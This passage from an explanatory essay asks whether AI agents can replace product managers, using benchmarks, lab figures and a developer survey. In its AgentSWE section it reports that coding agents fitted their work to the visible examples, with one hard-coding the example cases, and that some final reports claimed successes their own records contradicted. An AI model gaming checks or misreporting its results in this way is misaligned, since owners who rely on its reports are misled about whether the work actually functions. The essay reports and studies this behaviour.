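Agents often fall short even when the requirement is complete. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other AI agents, meaning programs that use a language model for one recurring job, such as translating scientific papers. Ten of the 25 tasks were to build a complete agent from a requirement in ordinary language, ten were to add features to an existing product, and five were to raise a working agent's score on an existing benchmark. The coding agent could try its work on two example cases. Wang and colleagues then ran the result on six hidden cases, which also covered parts of the requirement that the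 examples left out.

The best average was 19.1 out of 100 for building a new agent and 31.6 for adding features. Agents often fitted their work to the examples. In eleven attempts, the new agent scored at least 90 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. In one of these, the code had the two examples written into it. In the shop's case, such an agent might divide $50 correctly among three people but fail to divide $80 among five.

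Many of the programs looked complete but didn't work. Wang and colleagues traced hidden test runs of new agents and found that more than half failed outright, mostly because the program crashed or ran out of time. Reviewing the code without running it gave little warning, because programs that scored zero looked about as good as those that scored above zero. In 6 of 42 final reports on new agents, the coding agent also claimed successes that its own records contradicted. An owner who can't read code would have only that report to rely on.

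On the task of translating scientific papers, two examples raised the average score from zero to about 34, but two more made no difference. A shop owner who finds it hard to write a precise specification may benefit most from adding a couple of worked examples.

AgentSWE probably understates what agents can do now. Its tasks are harder than most features a shop would want, and Wang and colleagues didn't test the GPT-6 models. On SWE-Clar, GPT-6 Astra passed ten more jobs than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the stronger models in AgentSWE. Results also vary widely between attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol tried one feature task three times and scored 33, 33 and 90. An owner could run an agent three times and keep the best version, if they could tell which it was.

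### Choosing what to try next

Agents look much better at planning in AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended research problems, such as selecting data to train a model on. The model under test decided which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran them and reported the results. This kept skill at planning apart from skill at coding. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, and compared the models with the best expert on each problem.

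Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took an expert 40. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months. Their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration, so recent progress has mostly been in reaching good results sooner.

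Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for components that were new to the research literature. They found none, and none in the experts' submissions either. A shop that wants a bill-splitting checkout may not need new components, since such a checkout combines parts that other shops already use.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). This is broader evidence because it covers a company's real work. But a person still starts and supervises each task. If a researcher asks Claude to find out why a model has become worse at arithmetic, and Claude plans and runs the investigation, Claude has led the task, even though the researcher chose the problem. The 26% therefore measures planning at a level between choosing the problem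 and writing the code.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to give outside evaluators access to check such figures. The evaluation organisation METR spent August to October looking at how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to Globaia's summary, METR thinks that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and that AI accounts for most of the speed-up, mainly by helping researchers. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers told METR of "signs of life". This is compatible with the 26%, which also assumes human supervision. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning very far, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent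 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic has also compared Claude's judgement directly with its researchers', according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company took difficult moments from real research sessions and asked Claude for the next step. Claude's choice was at least as good as the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that these moments came just before a researcher took a wrong turn. Beating a choice that turned out badly is much easier than beating a typical one, so the figures don't show that Claude has overtaken the researchers, and the rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone. BeInCrypto adds that Anthropic doesn't think Claude has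 yet shown the taste to choose which problems matter most.

### How far research resembles product work

A researcher choosing experiments and a product manager choosing features both have more ideas than they can try, and both should use each result to decide what to try next. If agents need fewer experiments than an expert to find a good training method, they may also need fewer trials to find a good payment page.

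But a shop gets its results more slowly and less reliably. TasteVal's problems came with a scoring program that usually took less than ten minutes and gave nearly the same answer each time. Suppose that 2% of visitors to the shop's group-gift page buy something, and that a better page would raise this to 2.2%. By a common rule of thumb, a reliable comparison needs about

16 × p(1 − p) / d²

visitors for each version, where p is the share who buy and d is the difference to detect. That comes to 16 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.002², or about 78,000 visitors per version. Many small shops don't get that many in a year. Dorsey's idea of trying everything and keeping what works suits Cash App, which has millions of users, much better than it suits the gift shop.

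Jaffe and Sherburn found that models were worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. The best experts first measured how much the score varied by chance, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. An agent with the same habit would tell the shop's owner that the second payment page was better because customers had bought nine jumpers through it and seven through the first.

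Product managers also have to decide what counts as success. Group-gift sales might rise while returns rise too, or while customers stop buying gifts individually. To see how models cope without a clear measure of success, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of their problems, and the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts never tried this version, so their efficiency might have fallen as much.

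TasteVal always supplied the problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is probably the nearest test of setting priorities. In it, AI models saw 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and picked the better one in each. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model got about nine more pairs right than chance. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators said that tests of research judgement are easier to build where results are easy to verify. Training is probably easier there too, since a model can practise millions of times on problems that can be scored quickly.

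TASTE has a weakness that would affect any similar test of product managers. It scores models against the researchers' preferences, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks for it. The researchers also agreed as often as they did only after discussing their disagreements and revising their scores. Product managers would probably disagree at least as much about whether to build bill-splitting before gift cards.

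Most product decisions fall between these two tests. Choosing the wording of a payment link is like TasteVal, at least for a shop with plenty of visitors, and agents can probably do it well already. Deciding whether to sell group gifts at all is more like TASTE, because the shop has to wait a year for the result and will never learn how the alternative would have gone.

### Wants, authority and liability

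Even if agents came to write better specifications than any product manager, people would still make some of the decisions, for reasons other than skill.

What to build depends partly on what the owner wants. An owner who prefers generous refunds to the highest profit isn't making a mistake that a better agent could correct. The agent has to ask, or infer the preference from what it knows about the owner, and inference has limits. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* describes over 100,000 comparisons in which people talked to two anonymous AI models and said which they preferred. Predictions of their choices levelled off at 66% accuracy, and demographic details explained only about 1% of how people judged. An agent that had read the owner's emails for three years might do better.

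The same difficulty affects design. Li and colleagues left design jobs out of SWE-Clar because they are hard to score objectively, so their results don't show whether an agent can tell a payment page that strangers trust from one that looks like a scam. That depends on how customers react, so neither the owner nor the agent can settle it by reasoning alone.

Some planning decisions require authority as well as skill because they divide money or inconvenience between people, such as whether the shop or the customer bears the loss when one of five payments fails. An agent might recommend the fairest rule, but the staff and the customers still need someone entitled to choose it. Most developers seem to want to keep such decisions. When Ververs and colleagues surveyed 171 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, 83% said that people alone or mainly people should decide what a task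 must achieve, and 86% said the same about the final decision to release a change. They were more willing to give up other kinds of planning. Only 27% wanted the job of splitting work into manageable pieces to stay mainly with people, whereas the four experts of 2025 had kept it for themselves.

The survey records what developers think should happen, and they have an interest in the answer. Most respondents work in Germany, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. People who didn't use agents wanted to keep even more of the work, so opinions may shift as more people use agents. But the difference may also exist because enthusiasts adopted agents first.

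Nearly everyone in the survey agreed that developers must answer for their agents' mistakes. But accepting liability can take little time. A shop owner can approve a refund policy without reading it, as people do with a website's terms and conditions, and may do so for years if nothing goes wrong. The shop will pay somebody to read the policy only if mistakes are expensive, or if a law or an insurer requires it.

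These reasons protect the owner's role much better than the product manager's. The wants, authority and liability belong to the owner, and a product manager acts on them only because the owner has delegated the job. If an agent can do the translating, the owner of a small shop can take back the rest of the job and answer the agent's questions directly. The chief executive of a company with 5,000 employees can't do that, and will still need people to decide on the company's behalf. The number of people needed depends on how many decisions require a person, which may grow much more slowly than the amount of software, as a shop with ten times as many features could still have only one refund policy.
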